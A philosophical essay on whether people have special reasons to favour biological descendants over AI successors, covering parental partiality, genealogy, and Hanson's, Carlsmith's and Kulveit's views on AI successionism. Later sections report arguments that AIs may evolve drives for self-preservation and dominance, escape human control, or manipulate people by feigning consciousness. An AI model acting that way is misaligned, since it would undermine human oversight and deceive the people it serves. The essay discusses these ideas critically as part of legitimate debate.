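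Brewer-Davis objects that Kolodny never explains why encounters matter, and so cannot settle the harder cases. For example, two pirates might rob merchant ships together, but also care for each other, with one nursing his partner through scurvy and the other carving him a wooden leg. Kolodny denies that pirates have reasons to be partial to each other, though these two seem to be real friends. Brewer-Davis suggests that encounters matter because each person influences the other's mind.

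*Moral Partiality and Duties of Love* (Brogaard 2023) argues that a loving relationship adds weight of its own to what we owe someone, whereas some philosophers suspect that all these reasons for partiality are just ordinary duties. In Brogaard's example, Xander owns two identical cars and has promised one to his wife and the other to his builder for equally important meetings. After a thief takes one of the cars, Xander's promise to his wife excuses him from lending the remaining car to the builder, but his promise to the builder does not excuse him from lending it to his wife. Brogaard thinks that only loving relationships add this weight. Kin selection can hardly be the whole explanation of why the example is convincing, because husbands and wives are not usually close relatives. Partiality therefore has some support that does not come from the feelings the debunker attacks.

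Keller's individuals view conflicts less with impartial ethics than it seems to. According to Douglas, Keller holds that a child's own value is the source of her parents' reasons to favour her. Other children may be just as valuable, but her parents' relationship with her enables *her* value to give them special reasons. On this account, someone could accept that human descendants and artificial minds are equally valuable and still have more reason to promote the good of the descendants. But this would require a relationship with the descendants that enables their value to give such reasons, and Keller's account does not by itself establish that a genetic tie is enough.

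### A child switched at birth and a child never met

Suppose a hospital accidentally switches two newborn girls, and the families find out ten years later. Maria has raised Lena, while the other family has raised Maria's genetic daughter, Sofie. If both girls were in danger and Maria could save only one, few people would tell her to save Sofie. The accounts of partiality explain why, since Maria shares a history with Lena, knows and loves her as an individual, and has spent a decade on the project of raising her.

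Maria might still long to meet Sofie and feel some responsibility for her. But Maria also carried Sofie for nine months, and Anca Gheaus argues that pregnancy itself gives a woman reasons for partiality, so Maria's feelings are not clear evidence that genes matter morally. Pregnancy is not a factor in Jeff McMahan's example of a sperm donor who has given up all legal responsibility for his genetic children. Years later, the mother of a child he has never met asks him for bone marrow to save the child's life. McMahan thinks that the donor has a responsibility to help and that the biological tie is part of the reason.

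Beverley and Beebe, in *Blood is Thick but Unique Ability is Thicker*, put versions of this case to 240 people. Each participant read one of eight stories about a four-year-old with leukaemia. The potential bone marrow donor was a sperm or egg donor, a genetic parent raising the child, a parent raising the child without a genetic tie, or a stranger from across the country. Participants rated how far they agreed that this person had a responsibility to donate and that refusing would be wrong. The two ratings added up to a score from 2 to 14, with 8 as neutral. Scores were significantly above 8 only for the people raising the child, whether or not they were genetically related to the child. Scores for sperm and egg donors were not significantly higher than those for strangers.

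Genetic parents did score higher than the other parents raising the child. Beverley and Beebe think this is because participants assumed that few other people would have compatible tissue. They tested this in a second study that stated whether others could help. Participants held sperm donors responsible only when the donors were among the few who could. If this explanation is right, a genetic tie matters because it makes a person able to help when few others can, like the only swimmer on a beach when someone is drowning. That would not be a reason to prefer one's genetic relatives as humanity's successors.

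The first study still suggests that relatedness counts for something, though. Across all eight stories, being genetically related raised the expected score by about 1.5 points, roughly half the effect of raising the child, and the researchers found no significant evidence that this effect was confined to parents at home. The egg donor's story may also have misled participants. In the story as printed in the draft, the mother's husband fertilises one of the *mother's* eggs, so the egg donor would not be related to the child.

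### Velleman on knowing one's biological family

David Velleman thinks that biological ties matter even between people who have never met. In *Family History* (2005), he argues that it is wrong to conceive children with anonymously donated sperm or eggs, because doing so deliberately cuts them off from some of their biological relatives. He thinks children have an interest in knowing these relatives because much self-knowledge is like a family likeness, easy to recognise but hard to define. A woman who knows her parents, siblings and cousins can see her own temperament from the outside and learn from their successes and failures what someone like her might become.

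Velleman adds that family history can change what a trait means to the person who has it. His great-grandparents moved from Ukraine to London and then to New York. He wonders whether the quality that sometimes makes him a malcontent also made them emigrate, though he admits that this is speculation. He also cites a review which found that, in countries with open records, about half of all adopted people search for their birth parents at some point.

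Many philosophers reject Velleman's conclusion. Some critics, including Sally Haslanger in her reply to him, *Family, Ancestry and Self*, think such arguments overestimate how much people inherit. Relatives who grew up in different surroundings may have little in common, and people can learn just as much about themselves from friends or adoptive parents. *Does donor conception violate human dignity?* argues that opponents of donor conception apply a double standard about self-knowledge, and suggests that some obstacles can help people know themselves. Di Nucci, in *IVF, same-sex couples and the value of biological ties*, accepts that parents may legitimately wish for a biological tie to their child but denies that the tie has any value in itself.

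Brake and Cutas (2025), in *What Do We Owe Our Genetic Relatives?*, grant Velleman's premises for the sake of argument and ask what follows. A name or a written statement would not provide the self-knowledge he describes, so a child would need repeated, fairly intimate meetings that amount to a relationship. The donor may also be the wrong person to meet, since the child might resemble an aunt or a half-brother far more. So if the child's interest in self-knowledge is strong enough to create a claim against donors, it should also create claims against siblings, cousins and grandparents. Anyone who has lost touch with their relatives could make such claims. Brake and Cutas say this also applies to Daniel Groll's more cautious argument, which does not treat genetic knowledge as a privileged route to self-knowledge. They doubt that anyone can have a claim to a relationship with an unwilling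 person. For example, a woman who has just learned of her father's affair may be too distressed to get to know the half-sister it produced.

Even if Velleman is right, his argument offers little support for preferring biological successors. It concerns what children lose when they cannot meet people like themselves, and no one born in the year 10,000 will meet us. The resemblance will also have faded by then, since a person's remote descendants may carry none of her DNA. And if it is a misfortune to lack similar people in whom to observe one's own character, many artificial minds would avoid it, because a mind with a thousand near-copies could do this more easily than any human could with a sibling.

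### Partiality towards people nobody alive will know

A parent's relationship with a child is a good reason to favour that child, but the effects of favouring the child last longer than the relationship. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift defend parental partiality where it contributes to intimacy between parent and child. They think intimacy often justifies reading a child bedtime stories, even though this gives her an advantage over other children, but typically doesn't justify paying for an elite private school or setting up a trust fund.

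In *Parental partiality and the intergenerational transmission of advantage* (2015), Thomas Douglas objects that such advantages also pass to more distant descendants. He cites a comparison of the United States and several European countries in which the correlation between parents' and children's years of schooling ranged from 0.30 to 0.54, with a figure of 0.46 for the United States. As a rough illustration, if 46% of any advantage passed from each generation to the next, a mother who put her son one unit ahead of his contemporaries would also put his daughter 0.46 units ahead, his grandchild 0.21 and his great-grandchild about 0.10. The true effect of her efforts is probably smaller, because shared genes and circumstances also contribute to the correlation.

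Douglas argues that the later advantages need justifying as much as the son's does, and that the mother's relationship with her son does not clearly justify them. They seem to need justifying even if she never intended to benefit her great-grandchildren. Parents often don't intend the advantages they give their own children either. A couple may choose a private school for its teaching without thinking of the influential friends their daughter will make there, but those friendships still give her an edge that seems to need justifying.

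In his later paper, Douglas considers children who do not yet exist. In his example, a couple who plan to have a baby win £10,000 and save it for the child's education instead of giving it to a charity that educates poor children in Africa. Most people would see nothing wrong with this. Yet before conception the couple have no agreement with the child and have not begun to create her. It is also doubtful that they love her, since love seems to require attachment to a particular individual.

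Douglas supports the last point with a story about Bram, who is about to leave for a fertility clinic when a friend calls. The call makes him fifteen minutes late, so a different sperm fertilises his partner's egg and a different child is born. The couple would not mourn the child they would otherwise have had, so they were not attached to that child. Douglas concludes that either prospective parents have weaker reasons for partiality than actual parents, or philosophers have overlooked some of the reasons.

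The couple at least expect to love and live with whichever child they have, but nobody alive today expects to live with the people of the year 10,000, whose identities depend on millions of accidents like Bram's phone call. We can affect those people but they cannot affect us, so we also lack the mutual influence that Brewer-Davis describes. Someone who still thinks we have special reasons to favour them must therefore take Douglas's second option and find a reason that existing accounts have overlooked, and ancestry is the obvious candidate.

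### The genealogical argument

*Genealogical Relationships Do Not Support Indirect Speciesism* describes and rejects an argument that common ancestry gives every human a reason to favour every other human. According to this argument, relatives seem to have stronger reasons to help each other than strangers do, perhaps partly because they share recent ancestors. All living humans share more recent ancestors with each other than with any animal. So if common ancestry gives people reasons to favour their relatives, it may also give them reasons to favour the rest of humanity, including people whose mental abilities are no greater than some animals'.

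The paper measures *genealogical distance* by counting the generations between two individuals through their most recent common ancestor. Siblings are two generations apart, one up to a parent and one back down, and first cousins are four apart. Distance could determine reasons for partiality in two ways. On a *proportional* theory, reasons weaken as distance increases, so people have more reason to help cousins than strangers, and more reason to help chimpanzees than parrots. On a *binary* theory, only individuals within some cut-off distance count, and they all count equally. The cut-off lies somewhere between the distance separating the most distantly related living humans, who are fiftieth cousins by one estimate, and the distance separating the most closely related human and animal.

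Both differ from a *species-based* theory, on which people have equally strong reasons to help all members of their own species and no such reasons to help anyone else. The difference is clearest in the paper's example of Unrelated, a person scientists build from non-living material. He is physically and mentally just like other humans and grows up in an adoptive family without anyone knowing where he came from.

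| Who needs help | Species-based theory | Proportional theory | Binary theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cousin | Full reason | Fairly strong reason | Full reason |
| Fiftieth cousin | Full reason | Much weaker reason | Full reason |
| Chimpanzee | No reason | Weaker still | No reason |
| Unrelated | Full reason, if being human depends on genes, body or ability to interbreed | No reason | No reason |

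These are only the reasons that come from species or ancestry, and people may have other reasons to help anyone in the table. If all life on earth has a single origin, we are all more closely related to a mushroom than to Unrelated. The proportional theory still has the odd consequence that ancestry then gives us more reason to favour the mushroom.

The paper's main objection compares two cases. In the first, a stranger proves that he is your seventh cousin. He is in serious financial trouble through no fault of his own, and a large loan from you would probably rescue him. In the second, the loan is needed by someone unrelated to you whose life and prospects have been much the same. According to the paper, your reason to help the cousin is obviously no stronger, or at most negligibly stronger. The paper then argues that more distant kinship surely doesn't create stronger reasons, and that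 most humans are more distantly related to each other than seventh cousins are. The ancestry that all humans share therefore gives them at most negligible reasons to favour one another.

The objection applies even more strongly to remote descendants. Seventh cousins are sixteen generations apart, while the people of the year 10,000 are about 275 generations away from us, at 29 years to a generation. A binary theory would still include those future people, since our common ancestor with chimpanzees lived several million years ago, but the seventh cousin is a counterexample to that theory too.

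Someone might answer that a long-lost *brother* at the door would have a stronger claim than Unrelated, even with no shared past. The paper accepts this but explains it without assuming that genes matter morally. People benefit greatly from belonging to a small group whose members put each other first, and most societies already expect close relatives to form such groups, so helping the brother supports a valuable custom. A custom of slightly favouring seventh cousins would probably do more harm than good, because it would bring people little comfort and sometimes divert help from those who need it more. The paper acknowledges that this is partly an empirical guess.

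A debunker should be careful about relying on the judgment that a seventh cousin has no special claim on you, because that judgment also has an evolutionary explanation. A seventh cousin's relatedness to you is 2 × (½)¹⁶, or 1 in 32,768, so natural selection would have given people no special feeling for him. But the debunker does not have to prove that distant ancestry is morally irrelevant. Premise 4 holds as long as nobody has given a good reason to think it relevant, and the comparison with families does not provide one if shared lives and useful customs explain what relatives owe each other.

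Jaquet, in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, objects more generally to arguments of this type. He holds that a feature can justify discriminating only on the basis of that feature. If ancestry matters, it justifies favouring people by ancestry, not by species. This is a problem for someone defending the interests of *Homo sapiens*, but much less of one for someone who favours successors by descent, since she already discriminates by ancestry. The objection also applies to people who prefer biological descendants because they expect them to be kinder or to keep our culture alive. By Jaquet's principle, they should favour whichever successors are kinder or keep the culture alive.

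### Scheffler on attachment to humanity

Scheffler's account of why the distant future matters does not depend on relationships with particular people. In *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), he argues that philosophers have focused too much on duties to benefit future people and have neglected how much our present lives depend on there being any. He uses the example of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Everyone alive could still live a full life, but Scheffler thinks many would lose interest in much of what they do. Cancer researchers would see little point in continuing, and even music and scholarship might come to seem empty.

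Scheffler concludes from this that we have several reasons to care whether humanity survives. We have an interest in its survival because our activities would lose much of their value without it. Many of us also love humanity and would grieve at its end. Valuing something normally includes wanting it to last, so people who value a language, a science or a form of friendship have reason to want others to carry it on. Finally, Scheffler sees a kind of reciprocity between generations, since future people depend on us to exist and we depend on them for much of the meaning of what we do.

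These are better reasons to want humans to continue than any based on genealogy. However, the infertility story combines two losses: the end of humans and the end of everyone who might continue what humans started. To separate them, suppose the last humans know that conscious artificial minds will follow them and will love their music, extend their mathematics and understand their novels. A composer or mathematician would then have much less reason to despair, but the cancer researcher would not be consoled, because her work was for human patients.

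The reasons of interest, valuation and reciprocity therefore require successors who care about the right things, and these successors do not generally have to be biological descendants. Some biological descendants might not care about those things. People who share none of our languages, arts or moral concerns could not continue what we value, even if they descended from us. Kolodny's idea of solidarity supports the same conclusion, since an artificial mind that had spent its life working on a human science would share more history with human scientists than an indifferent descendant would.

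Love of humanity is harder to satisfy with a substitute. Someone who loves her town will not be content when a developer demolishes it and builds a better one, even if the new residents keep up the old festivals. Similarly, someone who loves humanity has a reason to want humanity itself to survive, and excellent artificial minds would not remove that reason. This reason supports partiality towards human successors without assuming that they matter more from everyone's point of view. On Frankfurt's account of love, this love would not be a mistake even if it came from tribal feeling, as a debunker may claim.

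People can value humanity for its own sake and still believe that artificial minds deserve equal consideration. *Slandering Speciesism* points out that people have long considered being human sufficient for having our moral status, but never necessary. For example, audiences readily accept the aliens in a Star Wars cantina as moral equals.

Love of humanity also does not support a preference for biological descendants, just as loyalty to humanity could include Savulescu's silicon neighbours. If a plague made everyone infertile and scientists built a new generation of people like Unrelated, with no ancestors, someone who loved humanity would surely feel that it had been saved.

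## Evolutionary arguments for and against treating AI as descendants

Nearly everyone in the dispute so far has assumed that AIs would not be our descendants. Hanson denies this. He thinks evolved creatures naturally favour their descendants and that future AIs will literally be ours, so an evolutionary account of family feeling gives us a reason to welcome them. He put the argument to a general audience in 2023 in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, and answered some of his critics in a blog post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*

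### Hanson's argument

1. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who exist alongside them, even similar ones, and to indulge their descendants, even very different ones.
2. A thing's descendants are the later things that resemble it because of its influence.
3. Future AIs will resemble us because of our influence.
4. Future AIs do not yet exist alongside us as rivals.

Therefore, people whose instincts tell them to fight future AIs for being strange are making what Hanson calls "a huge evolutionary mistake".

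The second step relies on a very general account of natural selection. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson says that selection operates wherever things tend to cause later things that resemble them and share this tendency. Copying DNA is one way to do this, and influencing other people's behaviour is another. If someone kicks a pebble into other pebbles, those pebbles are also the kicker's descendants in this sense, though they share almost nothing with the kicker and soon stop moving. A novel is a descendant of its author, and so are any writers it influences and their novels.

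Because so many things count as descendants, Hanson needs a way to rank them. He thinks the most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and are most likely to reproduce and spread widely in many circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to do well by these criteria because they are already inheriting as much of our culture as they can. The Quillette essay mentions laughter, love, friendship, law and democracy.

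Hanson's criteria about harm and support both make it harder to use this argument to defend replacing humans. Our grandchildren are our descendants by any definition, so AIs that displaced them would be harming our other descendants. AIs powerful enough to displace us would also hardly need our support. The criteria therefore support indulging AIs that live alongside humans much more strongly than handing the world over to AIs.

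### Two meanings of "descendant"

Critics told Hanson that he was using "descendant" as a metaphor, since AIs have no DNA and do not belong to our species. He replied in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that he means it literally, as a technical term in the general theory of selection, of which evolution through DNA is only a special case. He added that culture has been the main influence on human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years. One reader objected that very few evolutionary biologists would accept this usage, because in biology the word means biological offspring and their offspring.

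Hanson can define "descendant" as he likes, but he has to use it in the same sense throughout the argument. The evidence that animals indulge their descendants mostly concerns genetic offspring. If the word means genetic offspring, the first step is plausible, but AIs are not descendants. In Hanson's wider sense AIs are descendants, but the first step then implies that people evolved to indulge whatever copies their features. This is doubtful, since a cook may feel like a father to the apprentice who learned all his recipes, but probably not to a rival restaurant that copied his menu.

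Hamilton's rule cannot fill this gap. Suppose a gene leads a woman to have one fewer child so that she can build a machine. The machine has no human genes and adds nobody to the population, so no benefit to relatives offsets the lost child, and the gene becomes rarer. Cultural traits can spread in other ways. Suppose a baker has one child instead of two and uses the time to train five apprentices, and that each child has an even chance of taking up her method. The expected number of copies of one of her rare genes among her children falls from 1 to ½, while the expected number of people she leaves using her method rises from 1 to 5½. The theory of selection does not determine which of these results counts as *her* success.

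*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) argues against Hanson that each human is a collection of separate lines of inheritance, and that AIs are likely to inherit our ideas but not our DNA. Hanson's definition would also count the gut bacteria a person excretes as descendants, yet we would expect the person's DNA to take priority if it conflicted with the bacteria. On this view, hostility to AIs is not an evolutionary mistake, because one line of inheritance is competing with another.

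Hanson himself had made a related point in *On Evolved Values*, warning that people are not winning at evolution just because one of their habits is spreading. If someone makes the colour purple more popular while the other traits that led them to promote it die out, that person is losing, and purple will eventually decline too. AIs that kept our jokes and laws after humans had gone might be like purple in this example.

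He could reply that purple declines because it depends on the people who promote it, whereas AIs might sustain human culture without human bodies. He also thinks we should discard inherited traits that hold back the rest, such as genetic diseases and destructive cultural elements. But if we may discard the human body for the sake of culture, a mother could equally regard a culture that builds replacements for her children as the destructive element.

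### Parental feeling and its cues

Even if AIs are descendants in some useful sense, people may not feel towards them as they do towards children. Parental feeling responds to cues such as helplessness and living together. *Thou Art Godshatter* gives a similar example, in which an apple tastes good to an animal that knows nothing about surviving the winter. An AI that runs in a data centre may provide none of the cues for parental feeling, even if it has inherited much of our culture.

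Other AIs may imitate the cues, just as artificial sweeteners taste sweet but provide little energy. Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that where nobody moderates AI personas, selection favours those that get resources from humans by claiming consciousness, forming emotional bonds or triggering protective instincts. Someone might love such a persona as if it were their child, and on Frankfurt's view that love could give them a reason to care about it. But their love would be poor evidence that the persona was conscious or had inherited anything important from us.

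### Descendants who are also rivals

Hanson's fourth step depends on AIs being in the future. In the Quillette essay, he imagines someone who wants to stop people from leaving Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber and kill those who stay. He thinks this is a mistake because, before anyone has left, evolution gives people no general reason to favour descendants on Earth over descendants in space. He allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to do worse in space than other people's. With AI, a similar exception covers everyone who cares about their genetic line, because none of their genetic descendants will be software.

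A descendant can also be a rival. Children compete for food with their siblings and sometimes with their parents. AIs that had inherited all our culture could still compete with our grandchildren for land and energy, so evolved creatures would have reason to be both indulgent toward them and wary of them.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) uses Darwinian reasoning to reach a much more alarming conclusion than Hanson's. He expects selection among AIs to favour drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that selection need not make AIs selfish unless they escape human control, as domestic animals do when they go feral. *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of their argument, says that people are tempted to project "our own Darwinian demons" onto AI. If Hendrycks is right, two of Hanson's criteria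 conflict, because the AIs most likely to spread widely would also be likely to harm our other descendants.

### Why evolutionary success does not settle what to value

If all four of Hanson's steps are true, it follows that people who oppose AIs may be limiting the spread of their own features, but not that they should stop. A man could greatly increase his genetic legacy by donating sperm in every city with a clinic, yet hardly anyone thinks he has a duty to. Hanson writes that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring one's own generation, but natural selection does not approve or disapprove of anything. One reader of *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* objected that biology and tradition have led people to care about human descendants and not about AIs, and that applying the word "descendants" to both gives nobody a reason to care about both.

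Hanson's best answer, in *Neo Social Darwinism*, treats natural selection as a guide to how we can achieve our goals. If we want something to last long after our deaths, we have to promote things that will survive and go on promoting it, and selection largely determines which things those are. People like us are the most likely to share our goals, so we will often have reason to promote them. This is sensible advice, but it does not favour AIs in particular. Someone who wants humans to exist in the year 10,000 might conclude that nobody should create powerful competitors to them.

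He also considers the charge that he commits the naturalistic fallacy, here inferring that something is good from facts about evolution. He says the charge counts no more against his approach than against any other specific claim about where moral value lies. But people who make other such claims usually offer some reason to believe them. A utilitarian who says that happiness is good can appeal to what being happy is like, and Hanson would need something comparable to show that having many descendants is good. In *On Evolved Values*, he concedes that people may not care much about winning at evolution, and replies that tendencies like theirs will then become rarer, but this prediction doesn't give them a reason to want to win.

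To reach a moral conclusion, Hanson would have to add a premise such as "we ought to indulge our descendants". The debunking argument applies directly to that premise. Hanson's argument would then rely on an intuition closely related to the kin-favouring one, extended to favour AIs as well.

Hanson would also find it hard to reject evolutionary explanations of moral belief. On the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, he tells his co-host Agnes Callard that if creatures choose what they think is good, evolution will have to shape their concept of the good. One reader of *Neo Social Darwinism* suggested that accepting this doesn't require giving up moral truth, because cultures also learned physics through an evolutionary process, and physics is still true independently of that process. The comparison helps only if cultural evolution favours true moral beliefs, as experiments favour true beliefs in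 physics. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, thinks that genes and culture evolving together could have tracked moral truth, but probably did not.

If Hanson gives up the moral premise and says only that he wants his lineage to win, there is no moral belief left to debunk. He is then in much the same position as Panickssery, and people who want something else have no reason to join him.

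### Carlsmith on the fear of AI

Hanson has another argument, which does not depend on the meaning of "descendant". He accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" it, or treating AIs as outsiders whom they must fear and control. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the accusation, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to commit murder or overthrow governments, and to have values that would make the future worthless. If AIs are no more likely than future humans to do these things or have such values, the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

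Carlsmith argues that the people Hanson accuses are not simply prejudiced. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, doesn't object to minds made of silicon and would care about their welfare if they were conscious. Some differences also justify fear. If one man likes murdering people and his neighbours don't, they can reasonably worry when he gains power.

Hanson argues that AIs would be no worse than future humans, partly because developers will make them similar enough to us to fit into human jobs, and laws and social incentives will restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument. An AI could do a human job well without having human values, and laws that protect humans might stop working once AIs had most of the power.

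Carlsmith takes Hanson's other reason more seriously. Human values have changed dramatically over time, and Hanson thinks the main causes were competition, chance and economic change rather than reasoning. If so, humans ten generations from now may have values very different from ours even if nobody builds advanced AI. People who prefer biological descendants because they expect them to share our values would then have less reason for that preference, but no new reason to welcome AIs. Carlsmith says that if future humans' values would also make the world worthless to us, we need more control over the future.

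Many people, including Carlsmith, feel uneasy about controlling what future people will value. Hanson appeals to this feeling by asking whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not try to make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone, even a being who wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad of whatever process gave them their values. A better question is whether the Greeks *themselves* would be glad after careful reflection. If we could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would be glad that later generations abolished it. But this answer assumes that good arguments would persuade him to share our values, and Hanson denies that reason had much to do with how those values arose. If the Greeks would still be horrified by us after reflection, their example gives us no reason to stop influencing the future.

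Yudkowsky thinks that a small difference in values could have enormous effects if an extremely powerful agent pursued its values to the limit. Carlsmith points out in *An even deeper atheism* that the same reasoning applies to people alive today. Utilitarians who want to maximise happiness agree on most practical questions with those who want only to minimise suffering. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it of life. We can live with people whose values differ from ours partly because none of them can impose those values on everyone.

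This suggests that our safety depends more on how power is distributed than on who descends from whom. Carlsmith adds that a balance of power among rival AIs would not be enough, because humans with no power might still fare badly. One of his readers objected that adding powerful beings with different values can't be bad for us in itself, since otherwise population growth would be bad for us too. That seems right, but new humans don't usually gain enough power to displace everyone else.

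### Kulveit's explanation of successionist belief

The idea that AIs are our children may also appeal to people because it is comforting. Kulveit lists it among the ideas that cultural evolution can combine into a successionist ideology, and quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who calls future machines "our progeny". In the interview excerpted by Slashdot, Sutton also compared AIs to children, asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

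Kulveit identifies five sources of discomfort about AI. Many people who build it know the argument that it might escape human control, yet they want to see themselves as good. People are sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, and they dread a catastrophe. They want to be on the winning side of history. They have also learned to associate technology with progress, which makes the dangers of AI hard to accept. Successionism can relieve all of this discomfort by making the builders heroes and their work part of a good and inevitable future. Rival ideas can relieve it too, such as the thought that it is better for responsible people to build AI first, and Kulveit expects successionism to be less common than these.

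Kulveit supports this account mainly with quotations and a plausible mechanism. If it is correct, successionism should be most common among people close to the development of the most powerful systems, who Kulveit expects to feel the most discomfort. The journalist Jasmine Sun told Qureshi two anecdotes that fit this prediction. A man at a workshop worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after superintelligence arrives. Another person, who is very influential in AI, was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. But Sun suggests different causes for such views, including a belief that more intelligent species deserve more, and simple intellectual interest. She also doubts that the views are common in AI companies.

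In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which suggests that they generally are not concerned about this threat. People who do not expect a catastrophe have no dread that successionism could relieve. This counts against Kulveit's account, though not decisively, because a broad survey may not reflect the views of the few people building the most powerful systems. Kulveit could also say that researchers are calm because comforting ideas have already relieved their dread. To avoid counting both dread and calm as support for the account, a study could follow people who leave AI companies. If successionism relieves discomfort about their work, it should weaken in many of them after they leave.

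Some readers of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* doubted that successionists had ever been uncomfortable. One thought that most successionists never seriously consider the dangers because they assume that technology brings progress. Another argued that developing AI is the best way to prevent the extinction of all intelligent life in the solar system, and added that people who don't work in AI have no professional motive for believing this.

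### Comparing the two explanations

Kulveit's account and the case against the kin-favouring intuition both trace a belief to an apparently off-track cause. The case against the intuition has good evidence that people evolved to care for relatives and favour their own groups, but only indirect evidence that these tendencies produce a moral belief about humanity's successors. Kulveit's explanation addresses successionism directly, but nobody has measured how much discomfort contributes to the belief.

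The two accounts also explain somewhat different things. Debunkers use evolved feelings to explain why individuals find the kin-favouring intuition compelling, whereas cultural selection mainly explains why an idea becomes common. Similarly, if a club admits only swimmers, its admission rule explains why every member can swim, but not how any of them learned. Successionism might spread because it is comforting even though some people accept it for good reasons. To undermine a particular person's belief, Kulveit would have to show that the person holds it because it brings relief. Shiller's case for artificial replacement has premises that critics can examine, and they would still need to answer it even if Shiller found its conclusion comforting.

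Kulveit's explanation is also easy to turn against the other side. One reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* thought someone could write much the same essay about AI safety, and Kulveit admitted somewhat similar concerns about beliefs in AI doom. Another reader wondered whether expecting disaster might itself be comfortable, because further bad news hurts less when things already look hopeless, and nobody has to feel that their own failure will make the difference. Without evidence of how much each cause contributes, explanations like these do not favour either side.

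If off-track causes fully explain both beliefs, though, people have to set aside both the intuition that biological descendants matter more and the successionists' conviction that they don't. Discrediting the support for one belief doesn't make the other more likely. Similarly, if two fathers on a competition jury each insist that his own child played best, discounting both opinions doesn't tell the jury who did.

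Successionists who rely on the principle that everyone's good counts equally may have to set that principle aside too, if its origins are no better than those of the preference for biological descendants. Cofnas explains how people could have come to believe in universal benevolence without tracking moral truth. This is a "how-possibly" explanation, so it does not show that the belief actually arose that way.

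Doubting both beliefs equally does not make it equally reasonable to keep humanity or replace it. Kulveit argues that replacement might irreversibly destroy things whose value we don't yet understand. Humans can create artificial successors later if they wait, but might never be brought back once they are replaced. Someone who wants AI as a safeguard against extinction would reply that humans may destroy themselves while they wait, leaving no intelligent life. How long it makes sense to wait therefore depends on the size of these risks, which the evolutionary explanations of the two beliefs do not help to estimate.
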